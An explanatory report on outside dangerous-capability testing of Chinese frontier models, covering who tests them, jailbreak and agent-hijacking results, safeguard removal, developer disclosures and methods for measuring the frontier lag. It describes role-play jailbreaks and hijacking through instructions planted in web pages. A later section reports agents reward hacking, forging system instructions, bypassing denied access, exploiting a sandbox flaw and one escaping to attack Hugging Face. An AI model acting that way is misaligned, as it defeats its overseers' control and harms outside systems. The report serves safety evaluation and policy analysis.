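# Outside assessments of dangerous capabilities in Chinese frontier AI models

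## Which Chinese AI models have been tested for dangerous capabilities, and by whom?

Since January 2025, Chinese companies have released a series of large language models that come close to the best American ones, and anyone can download most of them. A dangerous capability assessment tests whether a model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a computer network or making a weapon. The large American developers publish the results of such tests on their own models. Chinese developers publish much less, so most of the public evidence comes from security companies, universities, a rival developer, a few organisations inside China, and government institutes in the United States, Britain and Japan.

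### The developers and their open weights

Most of the outside testing covers models from four developers. DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, drew worldwide attention in January 2025 with R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and released V4 Pro in 2026. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, makes the Qwen models. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes Kimi. Z.ai, also in Beijing and still known in China as Zhipu AI, makes GLM. MiniMax, in Shanghai, and Tencent, which owns WeChat, also build large models, but these are tested much less. US government reports call all of these "PRC models", after the People's Republic of China.

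Until recently these companies released most of their leading systems as open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine its output. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and modify it. A closed-weight model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude, can be used only through its developer's service.

Outside testers can run an open-weight model without the developer's permission. For its *Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, the US government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), ran the model on cloud processors of its own choosing and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to rule out a faulty set-up. Testers have less freedom before the weights are released. Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. On 23 July,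 the UK government's AI Security Institute and CAISI published a *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They said they ran only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted.

Criminals can use open-weight models as freely as testers can. The operator of a closed model can watch for suspicious requests and shut an account, but nobody can supervise or recall a copy on a private computer. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* (2026) quotes UK AISI calling this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". It also reports the benefits the institute lists, which are that users can keep their data private, adapt the model, cut their costs and rely on a system that no provider can change or switch off. Ding and Anderson reported in November 2026 that the security company CrowdStrike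 had found that hackers used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. This is evidence that attackers choose such models, but it doesn't show how much worse they would have done with another tool.

Adoption figures are patchy. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) reports that downloads of DeepSeek models grew nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, but does not give the absolute number. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, another strong Chinese model, spread more slowly. CAISI's *Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* (2025) found that a month after the model's release in November 2025, users of the model-sharing site Hugging Face had downloaded it only a tenth as often as they had R1 at the same age, and less than a twentieth as often as gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Ding and Anderson write that Qwen is among the most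 downloaded open-weight families in the world. Downloads are a rough measure of use because they miss people who reach a model through an app or a hosting company, and one download can serve a single hobbyist or a whole firm.

### What a model can do, what it agrees to do, and what its safeguards withstand

Press reports often conflate what a model can do, what it will agree to do, and how well its safeguards hold when someone tries to get past them. Reuters' *Chinese AI model completes complex cyberattacks in tests, raises concerns* (2026), for example, reported that GLM-5.3 had completed simulated attacks, that it had refused none of the offensive tasks, and that another tester had bypassed its safeguards with fairly simple techniques. Each of these claims needs a different test. A weak model that answers every request may be less dangerous than a strong one that usually declines, particularly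 if the strong one's refusals are easy to undo.

To illustrate the vocabulary, suppose a school's homework tutor is a language model that its developer has trained not to write pupils' essays for them.

A refusal is when a model turns down a request because it judges the request harmful or forbidden, as when a tutoring model declines to write a pupil's essay on the Vikings. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model answer something it would otherwise refuse. For example, the pupil might get the essay by asking the tutor to play a Viking who is reciting it. Testers send a model a batch of harmful requests, with or without jailbreaks, and report the share it answers. This share is called the compliance rate or, often in papers on jailbreaks, the attack success rate.

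Agent hijacking harms the user of an agent, which is a model that can take actions on the user's behalf, such as opening web pages or sending email. For example, a web page's owner might plant a line in it that instructs AI assistants to recommend the owner's bookshop. If a user asks an agent to summarise the page and the agent recommends the bookshop, the owner has hijacked it. When CAISI simulated this kind of attack on DeepSeek models, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and handed over users' login credentials.

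The tutor's trained reluctance to write essays is a model-level safeguard, stored in the weights. The school could add a system-level safeguard, such as a separate program that reads each reply and blocks anything that looks like a finished essay. A pupil who downloads the model and runs it at home avoids the school's program but still gets the trained refusals, which a determined user can remove. CAISI (2026) notes in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* that people who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however well these resist jailbreak prompts.

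This division between the two kinds of safeguard affects how to read comparisons with American models. Testers measuring the most a model can do have to stop it from refusing, because a refused task is scored the same as a failed one. In the Kimi K3 assessment, UK AISI and CAISI therefore switched off the system-level safeguards of the US closed-weight models. As a result, those models' scores describe versions the public cannot use, while an open-weight model's scores describe a version anyone can obtain.

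### The testers and their interests

No tester in this field is without a stake in the outcome, though the stakes differ a good deal.

CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, and President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate frontier models from China. When it published its DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates". A department that promotes American industry has an obvious reason to welcome that finding. But CAISI describes its methods in some detail, and for DeepSeek V4 Pro it committed to its benchmarks beforehand so that it could not choose them based on the results.

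UK AISI has no national champion of comparable size to protect, since Britain's best-known AI lab, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company. But it depends on American developers for access to their closed models with the safeguards off. METR, a nonprofit in California, is in a similar position. In 2025 it published time horizons for DeepSeek and Qwen models. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Both organisations can test Chinese models with public weights without the developers' cooperation.

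Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of the government's Information-technology Promotion Agency, writes mainly for people who patch software. Half of its report on GLM-5.3 is about how companies should decide which flaws to fix first, according to the news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The institute also disclosed that its first run had badly understated the model's ability because of the test settings, which a biased tester might have left out.

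Anthropic has the largest conflict of interest among the testers. It sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's and would gain if customers or governments grew wary of Chinese open-weight models. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview, whose release the company had restricted because of its hacking ability. A finding that a freely available rival is nearly as capable, and poorly safeguarded, supports both Anthropic's commercial position and its public case for regulation. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (2026) noted that the company was also considering a stock-market listing. These interests don't make the measurements wrong, and other testers examined the same model within weeks, so the results can be checked.

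Irregular, an AI security company, tests both American and Chinese models and makes money from demand for such tests. Other security companies have the same commercial motive. Cisco, which sells products for protecting AI systems, tested R1 with researchers at the University of Pennsylvania in January 2025, days after its release. Graphistry and Semgrep, which make tools for security analysts and programmers, tested GLM-5.2 in June 2026. Researchers at Graphistry also suggested that the model might be an illegal "distillation" of American ones, meaning that Z.ai had trained it on their output. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported the suggestion as unproven, and Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment.

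Universities supply many of the tests. Carnegie Mellon University developed ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks in which a model tries to turn a known flaw in Google Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack. CAISI, UK AISI, Anthropic and the Japanese institute have all used it, and Z.ai reports its own score in the model card for *GLM-5.3* (2026). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compiles results into an index of cyber ability, which Barry used to assess GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). Research on how agents behave has also grown. By September 2026, Reuters had identified at least 20 studies and evaluations that documented deception, concealed failures or attempts to get round restrictions by agents running on Chinese models.

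The two Chinese organisations that come up repeatedly are Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy specialising in AI safety, and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute that also builds its own models. Both know the Chinese companies far better than a foreign institute can, but both must keep working with those companies and with Chinese officials. Concordia's public comments can be favourable. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August 2026 to test and strengthen its safety controls. In ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a Concordia researcher said that, to the best of their knowledge, this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying an open release.

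### The main assessments

The table lists the main outside assessments in order of publication. "Cyber" covers tests of offensive hacking skill, and a cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a model attempts a multi-step attack.

| Published | Tester | Models | What the tests covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Cisco and University of Pennsylvania | DeepSeek R1 | Jailbreaks |
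| September 2025 | CAISI | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | Cyber, software engineering, science, mathematics; agent hijacking; jailbreaks; censorship |
| December 2025 | CAISI | Kimi K2 Thinking | Cyber, software engineering, science, mathematics; censorship |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning, mathematics; cost |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General capability; cyber; refusal of sensitive biology questions; agent hijacking; jailbreaks |
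| July 2026 | UK AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber, including cyber ranges |
| July 2026 | UK AISI / CAISI | Kimi K3 | Cyber: exploit development and one cyber range |
| September 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber |
| September 2026 | Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic | GLM-5.3; Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on one benchmark | Cyber; jailbreaks; removal of safeguards |
| October 2026 | Irregular | GLM-5.3 | Cyber; obedience to task restrictions |
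| October 2026 | Japan's AI Safety Institute | GLM-5.2, then GLM-5.3 | Cyber: exploit development |

Most of the tests are of cyber capabilities, and in 2026 nearly all of them are. Only one of these assessments, CAISI's of GLM-5.2, included a separate test of sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.3 is the easiest model to cross-check, because four testers published on it between 17 September and 30 October 2026. The choice of models has also tracked news coverage more closely than use. Alibaba's Qwen is widely downloaded, but it is not the main subject of any assessment in the table, and CAISI's work on Kimi K2 Thinking includes a Qwen model only for comparison on censorship.

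The newest models have been tested the least. By mid-November 2026, no outside tester appeared to have published a dangerous capability assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, Tencent's Hy4 or Alibaba's latest flagship Qwen. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had been tested on little more than the single benchmark in Anthropic's study. Ding and Anderson report that the makers of the first three models released them with reduced offensive cyber abilities, but nobody independent has confirmed how large the reduction is. Xiaojian Li, the founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told them that leaving attack material out of a model's training makes misuse harder but cannot eliminate the risk.

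The claim may be hardest to check for Qwen, because Alibaba released the new flagship without its weights. An outside institute can't run its own copy and can test the model only through a service Alibaba controls, with whatever filters the company has added. In October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce also proposed an export ban on AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, under which "world-leading" language models could face limits on deployment abroad. If the draft takes effect, the strongest Chinese models could become harder for foreign testers to access than they were in the summer of 2026.

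## What safety assessments do the developers publish?

Outsiders usually first see a Chinese model on the day it is released, so only the developer can tell them what was tested beforehand. DeepSeek and Z.ai have published some results that bear on severe harm, but with large gaps. DeepSeek's paper on R1 covers how the model responds to harmful questions but not how well it can hack. The company's report on V4.1 Flash, published a year later, includes hacking scores but no refusal scores.

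### DeepSeek's tests of R1

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with a paper that had no safety section. *Nature* published a revised version that September, and its long form, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), includes a safety report. DeepSeek did at least part of the work for that report after releasing the weights. It took some of the comparison scores from a public leaderboard in April 2025, and one of the models it compared with R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out a month after R1.

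DeepSeek publishes safety results for R1 alone, which anyone can download, and for R1 with the filter used on DeepSeek's own service. The filter checks each user's message for listed keywords. If it finds one, it sends the conversation to another DeepSeek model, V3, which checks the answer against eleven standards, including compliance with local laws and a ban on advice about hacking or making weapons. The service withdraws any answer that fails.

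The tests began with six public sets of prompts on subjects such as fraud, self-harm, violence and bias. DeepSeek then wrote 20 questions in Chinese on each of 28 topics, ranging from terrorism to marital ethics, and translated them into English for a total of 1,120. OpenAI's GPT-4o marked each answer as safe, unsafe or a rejection. DeepSeek also translated the questions into 50 languages and, in a separate test, combined the questions with 2,232 jailbreak prompts.

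| Model | Average safety score, six public benchmarks | Unsafe answers, DeepSeek's own questions | Unsafe answers, same questions with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 94.6% | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| OpenAI o1 | 93.6% | 9.0% | 12.1% |
| GPT-4o | 92.2% | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.3% | 13.8% | 29.7% |
| R1 with DeepSeek's filter | 95.0% | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| R1 alone | 85.9% | 25.2% | 85.9% |

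With the filter, R1 did about as well as the American models. Without it, R1 had the worst figure in every column, and jailbreaks raised its share of unsafe answers from a quarter to 86%. The filter reduced that share to 4.3%, largely because the service rejected 87.3% of the jailbreak prompts.

DeepSeek's conclusion that R1 performs "exceptionally well" on questions about illegal and criminal behaviour holds only with the filter, when 6.6% of answers in the category were unsafe. Without it, 28.9% were unsafe, a higher rate than for any of the other companies' models. R1 without the filter also scored 35% on HarmBench, one of the public benchmarks, against 83.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. DeepSeek attributes the low score to copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics. That would make the gap less alarming, but DeepSeek gives no breakdown by topic.

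The larger limitation is that all these tests measure only what R1 agrees to say. GPT-4o judged whether an answer met ethical and safety standards, and nobody checked whether a harmful answer would have worked. DeepSeek didn't give R1 any hacking tasks, test whether it knew enough biology or chemistry to help someone make a weapon, or test what it could do when left to act alone. Cybercrime was among the topics, but each topic had only 40 of the 1,120 questions.

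### Hacking scores from Z.ai and DeepSeek

Z.ai published even less about GLM-5.2 in June 2026. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI recorded that Z.ai had reported no results of its own on cyber capabilities, agent security or safeguards, all of which CAISI tested.

Z.ai did report results on coding, and placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight coding model. But on a software test that CAISI wrote itself to keep the tasks out of models' training data, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

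CAISI's entries show only that Z.ai had published nothing. Z.ai was able to run such tests, since its August 2026 model card for *GLM-5.3* included scores for the older GLM-5.2 on three hacking benchmarks. On one of them, the Chrome benchmark ExploitBench, Z.ai reported 24.4% for GLM-5.2, close to the 21.4% CAISI had measured in its own set-up. This suggests that Z.ai reports its hacking scores honestly.

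Z.ai broke this silence when it launched GLM-5.3. It published the model's hacking scores, which were near the best American results for finding security flaws but well short of them for exploiting flaws, and wrote that cyber capability had "developed faster than we expected". According to the DeepLearning.AI article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai had deliberately added training data and tasks that rewarded the model for finding flaws, but hadn't planned for it to more than double its predecessor's score at exploiting them.

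The model card contains no results from the two weeks of tests that Z.ai ran with vetted security partners before it released the weights. It also has no figures for refusals or jailbreak resistance, and nothing on biological or chemical weapons.

A month later DeepSeek published its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), which lists three hacking benchmarks beside its scores for mathematics, coding and office work. V4.1 Flash scored 88.1% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find and trigger known flaws in software. This was the highest CyberGym score in the table. On ExploitGym, where the model has to turn a flaw into a working attack, it scored 15.3%, less than half the 33.7% of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The CyberGym scores in DeepSeek's table all fall between 77% and 88%, so a lead on that benchmark is weak evidence of which model is more dangerous.

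DeepSeek addresses the risk in only a sentence or two, noting that these abilities are dual-use and encouraging people to apply them responsibly. The company doesn't name a score at which it would hold a model back, and its evaluation includes no test of refusals or of help with biological or chemical weapons. The report includes GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but that measures general knowledge of biology, chemistry and physics.

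Some developers publish hacking scores for their competitors' models. Z.ai ran Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max through ExploitGym and published the results beside its own, and DeepSeek's table includes Kimi K3. These scores are weaker evidence than an independent test because the publisher has a motive to choose settings that favor its own model.

For a while, Z.ai published more than benchmark scores. It kept a public list of vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had found in other people's software, and said that it listed only flaws already known to the public. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), reported in the newsletter *AI Under Heaven* in 2026 that Z.ai had since removed the list. Z.ai now says on its website that it will publish future findings through state vulnerability databases. The list was useful to outsiders because it showed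 what the model could find in real software rather than in a benchmark's imitation of it.

### What the technical papers admit about agents

Colville also read the technical papers that Chinese laboratories published in 2026 to see what they disclosed about agents misbehaving in training and testing. Events in the United States prompted the question. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skill, OpenAI's agents broke out of a sandbox, a walled-off computing environment, and attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the incident publicly before OpenAI did.

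A common cause of such behaviour is reward hacking, in which a system reaches a high score by breaking the intent or the rules of the task. Colville's example is a 2016 OpenAI agent that learned to circle a lagoon in a boat-racing game and hit the same three targets repeatedly, because that earned more points than finishing the race. Alibaba's Qwen team argued in a paper in June 2026 that reward hacking "is not a bug that can be patched" and follows from any long optimisation towards an imperfect goal.

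The developers' admissions vary a good deal:

- DeepSeek disclosed the most. Its model reached GitHub, a site where programmers share code, by other channels after DeepSeek had denied it access. It also tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems.
- Z.ai and Xiaomi reported that agents used whatever network access their sandboxes allowed to look for answers outside the test.
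- Moonshot wrote that Kimi K3 sometimes crashed its training systems because more capable agents "explore more aggressively". It didn't mention agents leaving the sandbox in search of answers. When Frontier Security, an American start-up, tested Kimi K3 in August in a sandbox that mistakenly left some websites open, the model went straight to GitHub.
- MiniMax was the least forthcoming. It described reward hacking in mathematical proofs and chatbots, and was silent on sandboxes.

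In September, an Alibaba unit tested whether its latest model, Qwen3.8, and several competitors' models would try to leave the sandbox to look for answers. GLM-5.3 showed the strongest tendency to do so, ahead of the OpenAI and Anthropic models, and Qwen3.8 also tried. Alibaba competes with Z.ai. The unit didn't measure whether any of the attempts succeeded.

Colville found no paper that disclosed an agent breaking through a properly configured sandbox or causing a security incident in someone else's systems. No outside evaluator had produced evidence of either. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* comes closest to such a disclosure. It describes agents that exploited recently disclosed flaws during training, including one in AppArmor, the Linux security module that DeepSeek uses to confine them. Other agents took answers from servers that store copies of software packages. DeepSeek doesn't report that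 any agent escaped, and a sandbox with a known, exploitable flaw arguably isn't properly configured, so its account doesn't necessarily contradict Colville's summary.

DeepSeek found similar behaviour when it tested the finished model on CyberGym. Although DeepSeek had cut off internet access and deleted the records of past code changes that might contain solutions, some agents took apart core components of the operating system to look for weaknesses. DeepSeek doesn't state how it scored those runs, which is a reason for some caution about its 88.1% score.

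These papers are more useful for confirming that an incident happened than for ruling one out, because a company writes a technical paper to describe how it built a model and can leave out whatever embarrasses it. Colville concludes that the papers are valuable but "should not be mistaken for a reliable incident-reporting system".

### Promises and grades

Zhipu (now Z.ai) was the only Chinese company among the 16 that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each signatory agreed to publish a framework by the next summit, in February 2025, explaining how it would assess severe risks and at what point a risk would become intolerable. Signatories could withhold details that would increase the danger or reveal sensitive commercial information, but not the framework itself. METR found twelve frameworks that companies had published by 2025, none of them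 from a Chinese company.

In December 2024 the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a government-backed Chinese industry body, published safety commitments signed by seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. The companies promised to test their models for safety and to be open about what the models could and couldn't do. The commitments are voluntary, with no penalty for breaking them. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with a paper that had no safety section.

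The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has a panel of experts grade AI companies. Its AI Safety Index of July 2025 gave both Zhipu and DeepSeek an F. In the December 2025 edition, no Chinese developer got higher than a D, while the best American ones got a C+. Two American companies, Meta and xAI, were also in the D range. The grades depend heavily on what companies disclose, so a developer that tests thoroughly in private can score as badly as one that doesn't test at all.

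### What Chinese rules require

Chinese law requires developers to test their models, mainly for forbidden content. Since August 2023, a company has had to pass a security assessment before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. A 2024 technical standard, which later became the basis of a national standard, lists 31 risks to test for, including threats to "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of personal rights. The company must assemble at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should refuse.

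None of these tests measures whether a model can break into a network or help make a pathogen. The company files its results with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which publishes the names of approved services but not their results. The duty also applies only to services offered to the Chinese public, and uploading weights to a foreign website does not by itself count as offering one.

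Similarly, Colville explains that under measures from 2025, Chinese companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but have no duty to tell the public. American federal law has no comprehensive disclosure requirement either. But in China, according to Colville, the victim of a runaway agent would report to the same authorities, so the public would be less likely to learn of an attack the way it learned of the one on Hugging Face.

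### Why so little appears

Cost, the simplest explanation, may well account for the lack of biological studies, which need specialists and sometimes volunteers in a laboratory, but it can't account for missing hacking or refusal tests. Chinese developers are small compared with their American rivals, and CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million. But DeepSeek writes that training V4.1 Flash required millions of sandboxes running at once, and running a public benchmark takes very little computing by comparison. CAISI also estimates that Z.ai was worth about $65 billion in July 2026, which suggests that the company could pay for more testing if it wanted to.

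The evidence for regulation as a cause is better. DeepSeek's list of topics in the R1 assessment closely follows the official one. Under economic harms, for example, it lists breaches of business ethics, infringement of intellectual property, disclosure of trade secrets and unfair competition, the same four that the 2024 standard names. DeepSeek seems to have tested what the regulator asked about. But this explains only what developers do test, since no rule stops them from testing more.

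Some developers have clearly tested more than they published. The most obvious example is Z.ai, which spent two weeks working with security partners. Hacking skill was also reportedly weakened in Kimi K3.1 Pro, Hy4 and the newest Qwen, which is hard to do without measuring it first. Marketing may affect when developers publish. Z.ai did not mention hacking when it released GLM-5.2, and published that model's scores only once it could show that GLM-5.3 had doubled one of them. Both Z.ai and DeepSeek present their cyber results as records among open-weight models.

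State sensitivity is the hardest explanation to test because it would leave little evidence. The best evidence for it is the withdrawn vulnerability list. Homeland Security Newswire's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, a shorter version of the ASPI analysis, infers that the government may stop laboratories from disclosing information they want to disclose. That is plausible, but nothing public shows whether an official intervened or Z.ai acted on its own reading of the rules.

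Severe AI risk can be discussed publicly in China. On 30 September 2026 *Study Times*, a newspaper of the Communist Party's Central Party School, printed an article by Zeng Yi, who directs a Beijing institute for AI safety. He warned of a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl and criticised those who "cover up problems with information silos". In the same month, DeepSeek published its hacking scores and described its agents' misconduct, without any visible consequence.

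The Ministry of Commerce's proposed export ban could change that, because a developer that published a high hacking score would give officials a reason to restrict its sales abroad.

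## How do outside testers measure these models, and how far behind the frontier are they?

CAISI gives its fullest account of how it tests an open-weight model in its July 2026 report on GLM-5.2.

### Running a test without the developer

1. CAISI downloads the weights from Hugging Face and runs them on cloud servers that it controls. It avoids the services of Z.ai, DeepSeek and other hosting companies, and warns that tests through those services might give different results, especially on safeguards.
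2. It adopts the developer's recommended settings, including the system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before a conversation) and the highest level of reasoning. It ran GLM-5.2 in a compressed form, with 8 bits for each weight instead of 16, because Z.ai seemed to serve that form to its own customers. On mathematics it also used a prompt from Z.ai, without which scores were 5–10% lower.
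3. It repeats a test for which the developer has published a score. If the scores agree, CAISI has probably installed the model correctly. It used the science questions in GPQA to check V4 Pro, and added a 2026 mathematics competition for GLM-5.2.
4. It connects every model to the same agent software, which passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results.
5. It gives every model the same budget of text to read and write.

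CAISI measures the budget in "weighted tokens". A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. An agent rereads its whole conversation at every step, so a long task uses far more input than output, and most of that input is repeated. CAISI counts every token the model writes in full and every new token it reads at 23%, then adds 2% of everything it reads, including repeats. An agent that writes 200,000 tokens and reads 20 million, of which 500,000 are new, has used 200,000 + 115,000 + 400,000 = 715,000 weighted tokens. The limit was one million on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 hard hacking puzzles, and on PortBench, in which a model rewrites command-line programs in another programming language.

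Choices like these affect the scores. CAISI notes that its results on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real software bugs, tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in instructions, agent software and budgets. Scores within CAISI's own tables are still comparable, since every model worked under the same limits, but they are hard to compare with scores that companies announce. CAISI's figures for the same model can also change between reports. Its July report gave GLM-5.2 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9 points. Two weeks later, the UK AISI / CAISI assessment of Kimi K3 gave GLM-5.2 24%, so a lead of two or three points is weak evidence that one model is better.

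The check against a published score also has a limit, because GPQA's multiple-choice questions could miss a fault that appears only late in a long agent task.

### Safeguards off for one test and on for another

To measure capability, CAISI switched off the system-level safeguards on the American models Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, as it later did in the Kimi K3 assessment. To measure refusals and resistance to agent hijacking, it used the public versions of Opus and GPT-5.5, with their filters on. The Chinese models had no system-level safeguards in either kind of test.

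An American model's hacking and refusal scores therefore apply to different versions of the model. The Chinese models' refusal scores don't apply to DeepSeek's or Z.ai's own services, which can add filters. The filters DeepSeek added for R1 had a large effect.

Both kinds of test left each model's refusal training intact, so a model's capability score is too low where it refuses a task. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ExploitBench tasks that CAISI checked for refusals, so its results on those tasks were not affected.

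### Putting many tests on one scale

In December 2025 CAISI published eight benchmark scores for Kimi K2 Thinking. The model scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on one set of mathematics problems (93.1% to 91.8%) but much lower on Cybench, a hacking test (40.0% to 73.5%). Those two results don't show how far behind it was overall.

CAISI's 2026 reports answer that question with item response theory (IRT), a method from educational testing. Examiners use it to work out, from one set of exam papers, both how able each student is and how hard each question is. CAISI treats the models as students and the benchmark tasks as questions. It uses the simplest version, in which each model has one ability, θ, and each task has one difficulty, δ. The probability p that the model solves the task is

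p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

A model succeeds half the time on a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and about 88% of the time if its ability is 2 units higher. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. For V4 Pro, the record covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks in five equally weighted domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

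The formula becomes simpler in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Rearranging it gives

p / (1 − p) = e^(θ − δ).

If models A and B attempt the same task, dividing A's odds of success by B's cancels out the task's difficulty and leaves e^(θA − θB). This ratio depends only on the gap in ability between the two models, so it is the same for every task.

CAISI reports abilities on a scale like chess Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a given task. The conversion multiplies a model's ability, θ, by 400 / ln 10 (about 174) and adds an arbitrary constant. For a gap of any size, the odds ratio is 10^(gap / 400). Only gaps have meaning, because adding the same number of points to every model would change no prediction.

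### GPT-5.5 against DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI rated GPT-5.5 at 1,260 and V4 Pro at 800, each give or take 28 points. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 14 times V4 Pro's.

V4 Pro scored 32% on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which gives it odds of 0.32 / 0.68 = 0.47 of solving a task. If GPT-5.5's odds were 14 times V4 Pro's, they would be about 6.6, and it would solve 6.6 / 7.6 = 87% of the tasks. It scored 71%, which is only about five times V4 Pro's odds. The margins of error don't explain the difference, because they only cover ratios from roughly 11 to 18.

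Most of the mismatch probably comes from applying a formula for one task to the average of many tasks, some easy and some hard. If 30% of a benchmark's tasks are easy, and V4 Pro solves 95% of those and 5% of the rest, its overall score is 32%. If GPT-5.5 has 14 times the odds on every task, it solves nearly all the easy ones and 43% of the hard ones, for an overall score of 60%. The same gap in ability can therefore produce a score of 87% or 60%, depending on the mix of tasks, and the real score of 71% falls in between. The effect appears across CAISI's results. Leaving out one mathematics test on which GPT-5.5 made no mistakes, the odds implied by the two models' average scores never differ by more than a factor of about five.

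The single scale also covers five domains, so a model gets one ability score for both hacking and mathematics, even though its lead may differ between them. The method assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. CAISI says it chose this version because it is simple and predicts results well.

Another problem is that CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the hacking puzzles and used IRT to estimate the 32% score on the full set. The example therefore tests the formula against a number that the formula helped to produce.

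### How many months behind

The frontier lag is the time between the release of a leading model and the release of a trailing model of equal measured ability. CAISI found DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April 2026, about as capable as GPT-5, released roughly eight months earlier. It rated GLM-5.2, released in June, level with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, a lag of about six months.

CAISI changed its tests between those two figures, so they don't establish that China gained two months on the United States. The GLM-5.2 report adds ExploitBench and drops abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro had done poorly. The two models' scores differ by about two points at most on the seven software, science and mathematics tests that both took.

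Most other estimates of the gap are shorter. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the GitHub user yaroslavvb (2026), found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older, on the Intelligence Index of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind closed ones from January to May 2026. Open-weight models are not the same group as Chinese models, but *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that counting only Chinese open models made almost no difference from July 2024 onwards.

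| Estimate | Date | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models | about 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and US models | about 6 months |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | GLM-5.2 and closed models | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open and closed models, many benchmarks | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| *How far behind are open models* | 2026 | Open and closed models, 17 benchmarks | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |

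Estimates of the lag differ partly because they count from different dates. Suppose an American company releases model A in January and a better model B in May, and an open Chinese model equal to A appears in September. Counting from A's release, the lag is eight months. Epoch counts from the last day on which the best closed model was no better than the open one. Here that is the day before B's release, so the lag is four months. Both methods are reasonable, but Epoch's gives a shorter lag whenever some time passes before the leaders release a better model.

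Epoch's rule for "no better" is also generous to open models. It recalculates its index on many random resamples of the benchmark scores and counts an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of them. When Epoch required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the lag grew from four months to six, the same as CAISI's figure for GLM-5.2.

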